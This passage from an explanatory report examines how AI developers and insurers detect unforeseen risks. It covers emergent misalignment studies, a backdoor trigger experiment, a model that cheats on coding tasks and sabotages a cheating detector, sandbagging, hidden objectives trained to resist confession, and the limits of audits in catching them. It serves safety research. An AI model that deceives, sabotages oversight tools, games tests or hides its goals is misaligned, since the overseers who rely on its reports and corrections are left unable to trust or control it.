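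In the same post, six months after the faulty update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. But in September 2026 it was still using the April 2025 version of its framework, which has no entry for either problem. Similarly, Anthropic lists sycophancy, the encouragement of users' delusions, and cyberattacks as subjects its researchers study in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, but the report has no chapter on any of them.

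### Emergent misalignment

The third problem was much closer to being unforeseen. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits, and published it that February as *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI.

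The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a second model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions for bored users. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

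Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved. So did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the original set was secretly giving people something harmful.

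Before publishing, the researchers asked other experts to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible results, which included the real ones. The experts rated the real results highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many would believe they had expected the results. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had given a partial warning in 2023, when they showed that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. But the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so a test designed around that earlier finding would have missed much of the new problem.

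In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. When the phrase was present, the model gave misaligned answers more often than the model trained without a trigger, but otherwise it did so less than 0.1% of the time. A tester who did not know the phrase would have had almost no chance of noticing anything wrong.

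Other groups soon reproduced and extended the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in one with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters controlled much of the behaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's alignment. The fix needs encouragingly little data, but developers have to notice the problem before they can apply it.

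All these researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, which left open whether the same thing could happen in ordinary development. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied conditions closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to behave badly in other ways. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but not in all agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. This cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer linked cheating with being bad.

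No developer had an entry for this mechanism in its framework, although some had entries for the result. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to argue that it had contained the risk from misaligned goals, but only once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. In February 2026, a year after the discovery, Anthropic gave sabotage by AI models a separate entry. It covers models that pursue dangerous goals only in some situations, which fits the trigger experiment well. The policy's changelog does not connect the entry with emergent misalignment, so the research may not have influenced the change.

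### How long the frameworks took

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-4o | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described beforehand? | Yes, widely | Yes | Only in part |
| In the framework? | On a watch list until February 2026 | No | The result in part, the mechanism no |
| First signal | Anthropic's own testing | Testers' unease, then users' complaints | An accident in outside research |
| First response | Restricted release, six weeks after internal use began | Withdrawal of the update, three days after rollout | A cheap remedy from OpenAI researchers, after four months |
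| Change to the framework | No cyber threshold in the July 2026 policy, three months after the announcement | None after 16 months | Related entry at Anthropic after 12 months, with no stated link |

The two companies dealt with the first two problems far faster than they changed their frameworks. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after it announced Mythos Preview, so a slow approval process can't explain the missing cyber threshold; the company chose to handle the threat outside the policy. OpenAI likewise added its new tests to its launch process without changing its framework. This may be sensible, because a launch test is quick to add and a framework should be fairly stable. But a company can usually drop an internal test more quietly than a published commitment.

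These cases don't show that developers will reliably act without a written duty, because both companies had strong reasons to act. The flattery was embarrassing and easy for anyone to demonstrate, and the hacking ability could have harmed Anthropic's own customers. A harm that builds up slowly, or falls on people who don't use the product, would put less pressure on a company.

Three cases chosen because they are well documented also can't show how often unlisted threats arise, or what share of them developers catch. The sample includes only failures that surfaced and leaves out any that no test measured and no user noticed, so it probably makes detection look quicker and easier than it is. The cases also include little that nobody had imagined. Hacking and sycophancy were known threats that the companies had left off their lists, and only emergent misalignment took most experts by surprise.

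A fairer sample would include the odd results and unease that testers reported before launches that went well, but developers rarely publish these. OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, and the public learned this only because the launch failed.

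## How insurers scan for emerging risks

Insurers have a routine for collecting vague early warnings like the GPT-4o testers' unease. They call it horizon scanning, or scanning for emerging risks. One of the best-documented systems belongs to Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Swiss Re began working on early detection in the late 1990s, according to the Geneva Association's *Making Risk Management Adaptive to a Faster, Taller, Bigger World*. It calls its system SONAR, for "systematic observation of notions associated with risk", and has published a selection of the results since 2013.

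Insurers have a commercial reason to spot new risks early. In Swiss Re's 2019 slides, *Emerging Risk Improving the top line*, a new risk develops from weak signals to a visible trend in losses and then to claims, and the insurer's freedom to act shrinks as this happens. An insurer that notices a hazard early can change the policies it sells next year, but it is too late to do that once the claims arrive, as they did with asbestos.

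### From a weak signal to a changed policy

Swiss Re's staff post "notions" of emerging risks on an internal website, where colleagues can comment on them. Contributors include claims managers and the underwriters who decide what cover to sell and at what price. Outside scientists also send in signals. A claims manager may notice an odd run of accidents, while a scientist may know of a worrying result that has not yet led to an injury or a court case.

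Specialists then periodically group related notions and assess how each group could affect the business, according to Swiss Re's *Emerging risks*. Most of the work at this stage is filtering, and Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework* notes that many notions will never become emerging risks.

The next step is to score each topic. The first public edition of Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2013) rated topics low, medium or high for their possible financial, reputational or regulatory impact, and estimated whether the impact would be felt in one to three years, four to ten, or more than ten. It also assigned each topic to the part of the business likely to be most affected, such as property, liability, or life and health.

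Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2025), for example, rates plastics a medium risk in the medium term, mainly for liability insurers. People have already sued over plastic pollution and its effects on health, and better methods of tracing an injury to its cause could bring many more cases. The rating will make a difference only if somebody in the liability business takes responsibility for the topic. That person could ask underwriters to charge more or exclude some claims, ask the reserving team whether old policies are exposed, and ask the capital team what would happen if hundreds of policyholders were sued at once.

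Outsiders can see much less of this last stage. An insurer can run an excellent scan without changing the policies it sells the following year. Swiss Re says it uses SONAR in strategic decisions, but its chief risk officer told Insurance Day that the published report was "a conversation starter".

Other scans differ mainly in who takes part. The CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, publishes an annual radar of risks over the next five years and beyond, which it also classes as low, medium or high (Insurance Insider, *CRO Forum adds biodiversity, mental health and inequality to risk radar*). At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many syndicates sell insurance, the central team has tended to publish long studies of single topics. The lists are not independent. Swiss Re drew on the CRO Forum's radar for its own 2013 edition, so a topic that appears on both may have come from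 the same people.

### What the scans report about AI

Swiss Re's 2013 list of emerging risks had one entry on robots and artificial intelligence. Swiss Re expected robots to become colleagues, cleaners and surgeons, and asked who would be liable for what they did. It rated the topic low impact and more than ten years away. By 2017, its list included legislation affecting AI (Insurance Journal, 2017).

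The 2025 edition lists eight emerging risks, at least two of which involve AI. Swiss Re gives deepfakes and disinformation a high rating in the short term, largely because they make insurance fraud easier. It gives shortages of skilled workers a medium rating, since automation could leave companies without people who know the job well enough to prevent mistakes. The second risk resembles the earlier example of doctors losing their skills, which OpenAI's criteria would exclude.

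None of the eight headings covers AI-assisted biological weapons or models that act against their developers' wishes, probably because insurers look for things that could lead to claims on their policies. A developer would therefore gain more from copying the process than the list. Insurers also find AI hard to price. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (November 2026) reported on a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that AI can amplify existing dangers as well as create new ones.

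### What the actuaries' survey measures

Two North American actuarial bodies, the Casualty Actuarial Society and the Society of Actuaries, have surveyed risk managers every year since 2008. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) describes the latest round, which had more than 350 respondents, over 100 of them senior figures such as chief risk officers. Respondents chose from a list of 17 risks. Of the senior group, 27% chose "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" as the risk that would affect their organisation most in three or more years, followed by financial volatility at 17%. Only 8% chose AI as the biggest risk for 2026.

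Other surveys show the same rise. AI rose from tenth to second among business risks in Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026*. Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat* reports that AXA's survey ranked AI above climate change.

These figures are shares of a vote, so they don't measure how likely an AI disaster is or what it would cost, and a larger share for one risk leaves less for the others. The AI option is also broad, covering any negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not. A consultancy that fears losing its clients to chatbots would choose the same option as an insurer that fears claims over a chatbot's bad advice. This may help explain why 53% of the senior consultants chose AI for the longer term, compared with 18% of their counterparts at property and casualty insurers.

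The wording of the list also affects the results. In 2020 the survey had only two technology headings, one for cyber risks and one for "disruptive technology", whose examples included drones and self-driving cars. Some of AI's rise may come from having its own heading. The 2026 list had no entry for social inflation, the tendency of lawsuits and jury awards to push up liability claims faster than economic conditions explain, although the 2020 list had included it under liability regimes. It appeared in the 2026 results only because respondents could write in a risk of their own. Among senior respondents at property and casualty insurers, 11%, or only about five people, named it as their biggest risk for 2026.

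Rankings of current risks largely follow the news. *18th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (Schraub and Rudolph, 2025) compares answers from November 2024 with answers from May 2025, after new American tariffs had shaken the markets. The share of respondents who chose financial volatility as the top current risk rose from 12% to 36%. The share who chose war fell from 13% to 2%, although there had been no breakthrough in the conflicts then under way. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a question about current risks should reflect current events.

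Answers about emerging risks moved less. Financial volatility rose from 6% to 11% of the votes, and war lost about four percentage points. AI's position also seems to be more than a one-year fashion, since disruptive technology had been among the top three emerging risks since 2023. But recent events can still affect the longer-term answers. Climate change dropped out of the top five in 2026, and The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026* suggests that newer worries may have crowded it out. The lack of a hurricane landfall in the continental United States the year before may also have contributed. Bean and Hall suggest another explanation, that insurers now model climate risk well enough to stop calling it emerging.

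### How often the lists are right

The clearest published test of a horizon scan comes from conservation. In 2009, a group of scientists listed 15 little-known issues that might affect the world's wildlife. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) checked what had become of them. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 had at least a moderate effect, which is a good result for such little-known issues.

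The test was still generous. The scan's own organisers ran it, and they judged each issue by its progress in scientific papers and the news rather than by the damage it caused. They also checked only issues already on the list, so they could not tell how many important ones the scan had missed.

Insurers have published less. Verisk's *Will an emerging risk become an emerged risk?* announces a project to work out why some feared risks faded while others cost billions. In *Most Dangerous Emerging Risks* (2015), the trade magazine Risk & Insurance graded some of its own past warnings and found them often uncannily accurate, but it chose which warnings to grade, and that usually produces good results.

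Swiss Re's 2013 list of 27 topics is old enough to check roughly against what has happened since. The table does this for some of the clearer topics.

| Topic in 2013 | Swiss Re's rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long power blackout from a solar storm or terrorist attack | High, 1–3 years | Has not happened |
| Runaway inflation and surging bond yields | High, 1–3 years | Both rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 |
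| Electromagnetic fields | High, over 10 years | No wave of successful injury claims |
| Nanotechnology | High, over 10 years | No wave of successful injury claims |
| Cyberattacks | Medium, 1–3 years | NotPetya, a single attack in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion |
| More and larger lawsuits | Medium, 1–3 years | US liability insurers lost $43 billion on cover for bodily injury in the five years to 2024 |
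| Toxic substances at work, including the chemical PFOA | Medium, 1–3 years | In 2023, 3M agreed to pay over $10 billion for PFOA and related chemicals in drinking water |
| Emerging infectious diseases | Medium, 1–3 years | COVID-19 |
| Social unrest | Low, 1–3 years | Riots in Chile, the United States and South Africa between 2019 and 2021 each cost insurers over $1 billion |

That makes six hits and three topics that have so far come to nothing. Electromagnetic fields and nanotechnology look like false alarms, but it is a little early to be sure, because Swiss Re expected them to take more than ten years and asbestos took several decades. Many of the other topics, such as "big data" and "changing lifestyles", are too vague to score. The conservation scanners had the same problem, and report in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist, 2019) that specific entries, such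 as lionfish invading the Atlantic, tend to do better than general ones.

The ratings were less accurate than the list itself. Five of the six hits had a medium or low rating, and only one of the six topics rated high, inflation, is a clear hit. An insurer that prepared only for the high-rated topics would have been unprepared for most of what went wrong. The timing was also poor, since most of the losses came after the three-year window had closed.

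The list also had misses. For example, nothing on it resembles Russia's decision in 2022 to keep hundreds of leased foreign aircraft, which cost aviation insurers billions. Swiss Re shouldn't be judged too harshly for this, because it said the report was not a forecast and deliberately left out well-known risks such as climate change. Swiss Re also says on its *SONAR* web page that the published topics don't represent all the emerging risks it faces. But a list of 27 broad topics will match some later events by luck, and nobody has worked out how many matches to expect.

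### The pandemic that was on the list

COVID-19 is the best-known case of a risk that insurers had listed but were still unprepared for. In 2008, Lloyd's published a report on what a pandemic could cost insurers, and the British government's first public risk register listed pandemic flu among the gravest dangers facing the country. Swiss Re had infectious diseases on its list in 2013 and 2017.

Even so, risk managers gave pandemics little attention. In the actuaries' survey reported in Rudolph (2021), *14th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks*, the share of respondents who named pandemics as the top current risk rose to 8% in 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, fell back to 2% by 2019, and reached 45% in 2020. Verisk, an insurance data company, reports in *Emerging risk and resilience* that pandemics went out in the first round of its knockout poll every year from 2014 to 2018, then led in 2020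 and 2021. Some respondents to the actuaries' survey had prepared pandemic scenarios, but most had done little or nothing, according to The Actuary's *An Evolving Emerging Risk*. PropertyCasualty360's *Top 5 things keeping risk managers awake at night* (2025) notes that pandemics were slipping down the rankings again within a few years.

Some of the biggest disputes came from business-interruption insurance, which pays for profits a company loses when it can't operate, usually because of damage to its premises, such as a fire in a restaurant's kitchen. Many British policies also had extensions for other interruptions. Some covered an outbreak of disease within a certain distance, often 25 miles, and others covered closure by the authorities. Insurers seem to have had local events in mind, such as food poisoning at a hotel. They had not made clear what would happen if the government closed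 most of the country's restaurants in the same week.

When it did, in March 2020, many insurers refused to pay. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British insurers treat customers, took eight of them to court over a sample of 21 policy wordings. It estimated that the outcome could affect 370,000 policyholders.

Much of the dispute was about causation. In January 2021 the Supreme Court held that every case of the disease in the country had helped to cause the lockdown, so a policyholder needed to show only that at least one had occurred within the distance set by the policy. It rejected the insurers' argument that local cases had not caused a pub's loss because the government was responding to a national epidemic, and the pub would have had to close even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill. The judges compared the cases to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when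 thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, so that no single person's push is necessary but each helps to cause the crash.

Policies that listed the diseases they covered generally did not pay for COVID-19, because the lists were written before it existed. Policies that covered any "notifiable" disease, meaning one that doctors must report to the authorities, did cover it once the government added it to the register in March 2020. Two insurers with the same forecast could therefore owe very different amounts because of a few words in their contracts.

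After the judgment, the Association of British Insurers expected its industry to pay over £1.8 billion for all COVID-19 claims, including business interruption. Lloyd's, which insures risks around the world, reported £3.4 billion of COVID-19 losses for 2020 after reinsurance, including large claims for cancelled events. Lloyd's survived comfortably enough but made a loss for the year.

The 2013 edition of SONAR helps explain how this could happen to an industry that had foreseen a pandemic. Swiss Re assigned infectious diseases to life and health insurance, and the entry discusses only deaths and illness. A separate entry on supply chains mentions pandemics as a cause of disruption, and raises the problem of insuring interruptions that involve no physical damage. The report covered both halves of the threat, but in different sections and for different departments. The British government made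 a similar mistake. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned for influenza.

American insurers were better at turning the warning into contract terms. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the organisation that drafts many of their standard policies introduced an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Many property policies contained it by 2020, and American courts mostly sided with the insurers, often for the additional reason that a lockdown does not physically damage a building. This left customers with the losses, but it shows that the warning was good enough to act on fourteen years in advance, and that the main failure in Britain was in getting the risk from the list into the contracts.

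### What a developer's scan would need

AI developers already have good sources of weak signals. The people who read user complaints and incident reports are their equivalent of claims managers, and the engineers who decide what a model may do and for whom are their equivalent of underwriters. Developers can also follow outside research and lawsuits. A standing scan would give all these people one place to report something odd before they can explain it. A tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off could have reported that there, and somebody could have looked for similar reports. The scan itself need not be expensive. The conservation scan had a budget of £9,000 a year, according to The Applied Ecologist, though a developer would need to spend much more to follow up on what its own scan found.

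Each threat that gets through the filter needs an owner who can change something, such as a launch test or a monitor. The owner should also have to consult every team the threat could affect. Swiss Re assigned each topic to one part of the business, so pandemics went to life and health, though they could affect other parts too. At an AI company, a model's new skill at persuasion might matter to the fraud team and the people who train the next model on user ratings, as well as to the policy team.

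The owner also needs a deadline, and OpenAI has not set one for autonomous replication. A developer could give itself 90 days either to start tracking a threat, to hand it to a named team for further study until a fixed date, or to drop it. Insurers can work in annual cycles because most of their risks develop over years, but Anthropic took six weeks with Mythos Preview.

Finally, the developer should keep a record of every threat it considers, including the ones it drops, with its reasons and the evidence that would make it reconsider. Company lawyers may reasonably object, because someone harmed by a dropped threat could use the record in court, so a developer might prefer to show it only to an outside auditor. But without the record, nobody can check how well the scan works. After each serious incident, the developer could look up whether anyone had reported the problem, what rating it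 got, and who decided not to act on it.

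## Searching AI models for failures nobody has named

A horizon scan collects oddities that people have already found. Developers can also search for new ones by testing a model in many situations and studying what it does, without deciding beforehand which harm to look for. SaferAI's researchers found no framework that commits its developer to this kind of search, but Anthropic and OpenAI both do it and have published details of their methods.

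### People and automated auditors

The simplest method is to let people talk to the model. A tester gets access, some time and a loose brief, and returns transcripts and notes on anything that seemed wrong. People can notice problems they can't name, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but they are slow. Someone who has 50 long conversations a day would need about 200 working days, on average, to see a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

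Developers also learn about unexpected behaviour from tests they ran for other reasons. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 through a long alignment assessment before releasing it in February 2026. It then saw the model behave in mildly concerning ways in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The assessment had not led Anthropic to expect this behaviour.

In automated auditing, a second AI model does the tester's job, so a developer can run hundreds of conversations cheaply. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed", a short instruction that describes a situation, such as an AI system coming across private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An auditor model then writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools that the model being tested uses. Finally, a judge model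 scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other traits.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes tests in which two auditors ran 181 seeds on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored high for deceiving users, which showed researchers where to look. They had to read its transcripts to find the more specific pattern, in which the model did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

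Petri's main weakness is that somebody has to think of the seeds. They are less specific than threat models, and the auditor can move far from them, but a situation that no seed suggests will probably not come up. Realism is another difficulty. When Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios less obvious, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that these models had probably just failed to notice the temptation, so a better score does not always show that a model resisted it.

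The auditor's briefing can change the results even more. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Three judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor also received records of how the target had behaved on a similar test, the average score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. When it received a real codebase, which earlier research had recommended for realism, the score for another pair fell from 4.8 to 1.3.

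Slater and colleagues then gave the auditor the abstract of the paper about the similar test, but no records. The abstract explained what kind of cheating to look for, and it produced most of the increase. The increase disappeared when they framed the same behaviour differently, so the result may not hold widely. But if auditors search much better with a description of the failure, their scores on listed failures will overstate how well they find unlisted ones, which nobody has described.

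### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models on real user conversations. OpenAI samples recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of known kinds. It then estimates how common each kind will be and checks the estimates against real traffic after release.

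Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over that period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The audit would have caught this before release, but OpenAI ran it afterwards, when the researchers already knew about it. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and the researchers accept that one such case is limited evidence of what the audit can find.

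OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour already on the list, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Some estimates were much further off. The replay for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, an audit of 100,000 replayed replies would have had about two examples to find instead of 35.

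The sample also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Old conversations can't show what people will ask for once a model can do something new, either. Agent sessions are harder to replay, because agents act on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

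Outside researchers can do a less accurate version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

### Comparing models, sorting records and looking inside

Researchers can also search directly for differences between a new model and its predecessor, which they call model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In the first, both models answer the same prompts, and another language model reads the answers and suggests how they differ. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, or features, which researchers can label. The two methods did about equally well overall.

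Model diffing produces a list of possible differences, many of which will be harmless changes of style. It also misses any flaw that both models share. This is a serious gap if the old model was too weak for the flaw to matter and the new one isn't.

*Crosscoders* extend the comparison to the models' internal activity. A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, and researchers look for features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to uncover potential "unknown unknowns", even when the models have different designs. Researchers still have to check whether such a feature affects what the model does.

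Other interpretability tools examine a single model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had its interpretability researchers spend several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought they would probably have found any harmful goal that was active in many kinds of situations, but did not expect them to find one that appeared only in situations they hadn't studied.

Developers also have complaints, incident reports and flagged conversations from real use. A language model can summarise each record and group similar ones, so staff read a few dozen groups instead of thousands of records. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a version of this for agents that operate a computer. The researchers made small changes to harmless instructions until the agents did something unsafe. They then had a model sort summaries of the failures into new categories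 by the patterns that triggered them.

This method finds only failures that somebody recorded. A user whom a chatbot has manipulated may see nothing to complain about. Grouping can also hide the records that matter most, because software that puts every record into a group will put the only report of a new problem into the most similar large group. Staff should have the software set aside records that fit no group, and read those first.

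### Auditing games

It is hard to tell whether a search of an ordinary model worked, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. In an auditing game, researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and challenge investigators to discover what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model they had trained to seek high scores from its training process and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone.

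Anthropic has also tested its automated audit on flawed models. The audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given an older Claude model through its instructions. One of the three it missed was a form of sandbagging on research, which is among the most important behaviours to catch. The audit also rated all four models from Anthropic's study of natural emergent misalignment as worse behaved than comparable models. Separately, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These are good results, but researchers had not trained the sabotage models to hide what they did, and all the models tested were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was using these results to help show was safe.

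AuditBench is a larger and harder test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess. They made one model for each combination of behaviour and methods, 56 in total.

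The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the investigator made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The table gives the average success rate for some of the tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
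|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the target continues a plain text, outside any chat), with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's next message), with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the investigator writes the start of the target's answer), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
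| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model, which wrote many varied prompts for each technique, accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, investigators often left a good tool unused. For example, they never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Some tools made the search worse. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Investigators with Petri's transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions of their own as those without them, and half of the investigators with transcripts used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Developers should expect something similar from human investigators who start from a framework's list of threats.

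Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to AI governance. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when it used the helper with either text completion or prefilling.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it found an average of 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points in that group. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that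 nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

Most features of the game probably make it easier than a real search. The investigator knew there was something to find, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Such narrow training also tends to leave traces that tools can detect, whereas a flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave fewer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

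Investigators also find a flaw more often when it appears in the model's written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The auditor found racial bias most often and age bias least. Its success rate had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the bias appeared in each model's reasoning. A flaw that never appears there is therefore likely to be among the last an audit finds.

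### Estimating what the search missed

After a search, a developer has a list of failures but no direct way of knowing what is missing from it. Statisticians have several ways to estimate how much is missing, which work for butterfly species and software bugs as well as for AI failures.

The Good–Turing estimate is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a developer has recorded 2,000 failures and sorted them into types, and 40 of the failures are the only example of their type. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then about

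$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{40}{2000} = 2\%$$

where *N* is the number of recorded failures and *N*₁ the number of types seen exactly once. To see why, take one record at random out of the pile and ask whether its type appears anywhere in the rest. For 40 of the 2,000 records it doesn't, so 2% of the time the removed record would look new to someone who had seen only the others. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

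If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, about one conversation in 50,000 will go wrong in a new way. A service with a million conversations a day would then probably have around 20 such failures on the first day.

The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the failures. If they count flattery about poems and flattery about business plans as different types, more types will have only one example and the estimated missing mass will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The new 2% could be harmless oddities or could include the worst failure the model has ever had.

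A second method needs two teams. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 30 types of failure and team B, working separately, finds 20, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team A found half of B's types, so it probably found about half of all types. The estimated total is

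$$\frac{30 \times 20}{10} = 60$$

The teams have found 40 different types between them, which leaves about 20 unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared 7 types instead of 10, the estimated total would be 86, and if they had shared 13, it would be 46.

The calculation assumes that one team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other team found it. Two teams with the same training and tools will tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 types of failure that both teams could find and another 60 that neither could. The same lists would still give an estimate of 60, but the true total would be 120.

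Giving the teams different tools helps. In AuditBench, investigators with Petri's transcripts found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, chat did better, finding it in 60 runs compared with 37 for the transcripts. But if one team looks only at coding and the other only at medical advice, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

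For a particular kind of failure that has never happened, developers can use the rule of three. If the failure has a probability *p* in each trial, the chance of 10,000 trials without one is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

If a model's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 trials is 5%. A developer that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Over a billion uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow up to 300,000 expected failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure per billion uses, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

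OpenAI made a more cautious calculation of this kind for GPT-5.4, using a method it had published before looking at the data. After release, it audited about 700,000 replies from real use and found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any unseen type at about 1 in 230,000 replies. But an audit can easily overlook a single bad reply, so Williams and colleagues assumed only that theirs would notice any type that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten unknown types, so they limited the chance of missing each one to 0.5%.

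The researchers could be that sure of seeing a type ten times only if it was common enough to appear 20 times on average. The ceiling is therefore about 1 in 35,000 replies, or nearly 29,000 cases of each type per billion. Even this figure assumes that the audit notices everything that happens ten times, and the main evidence for that is the single case of calculator hacking.

### From one example to a rate

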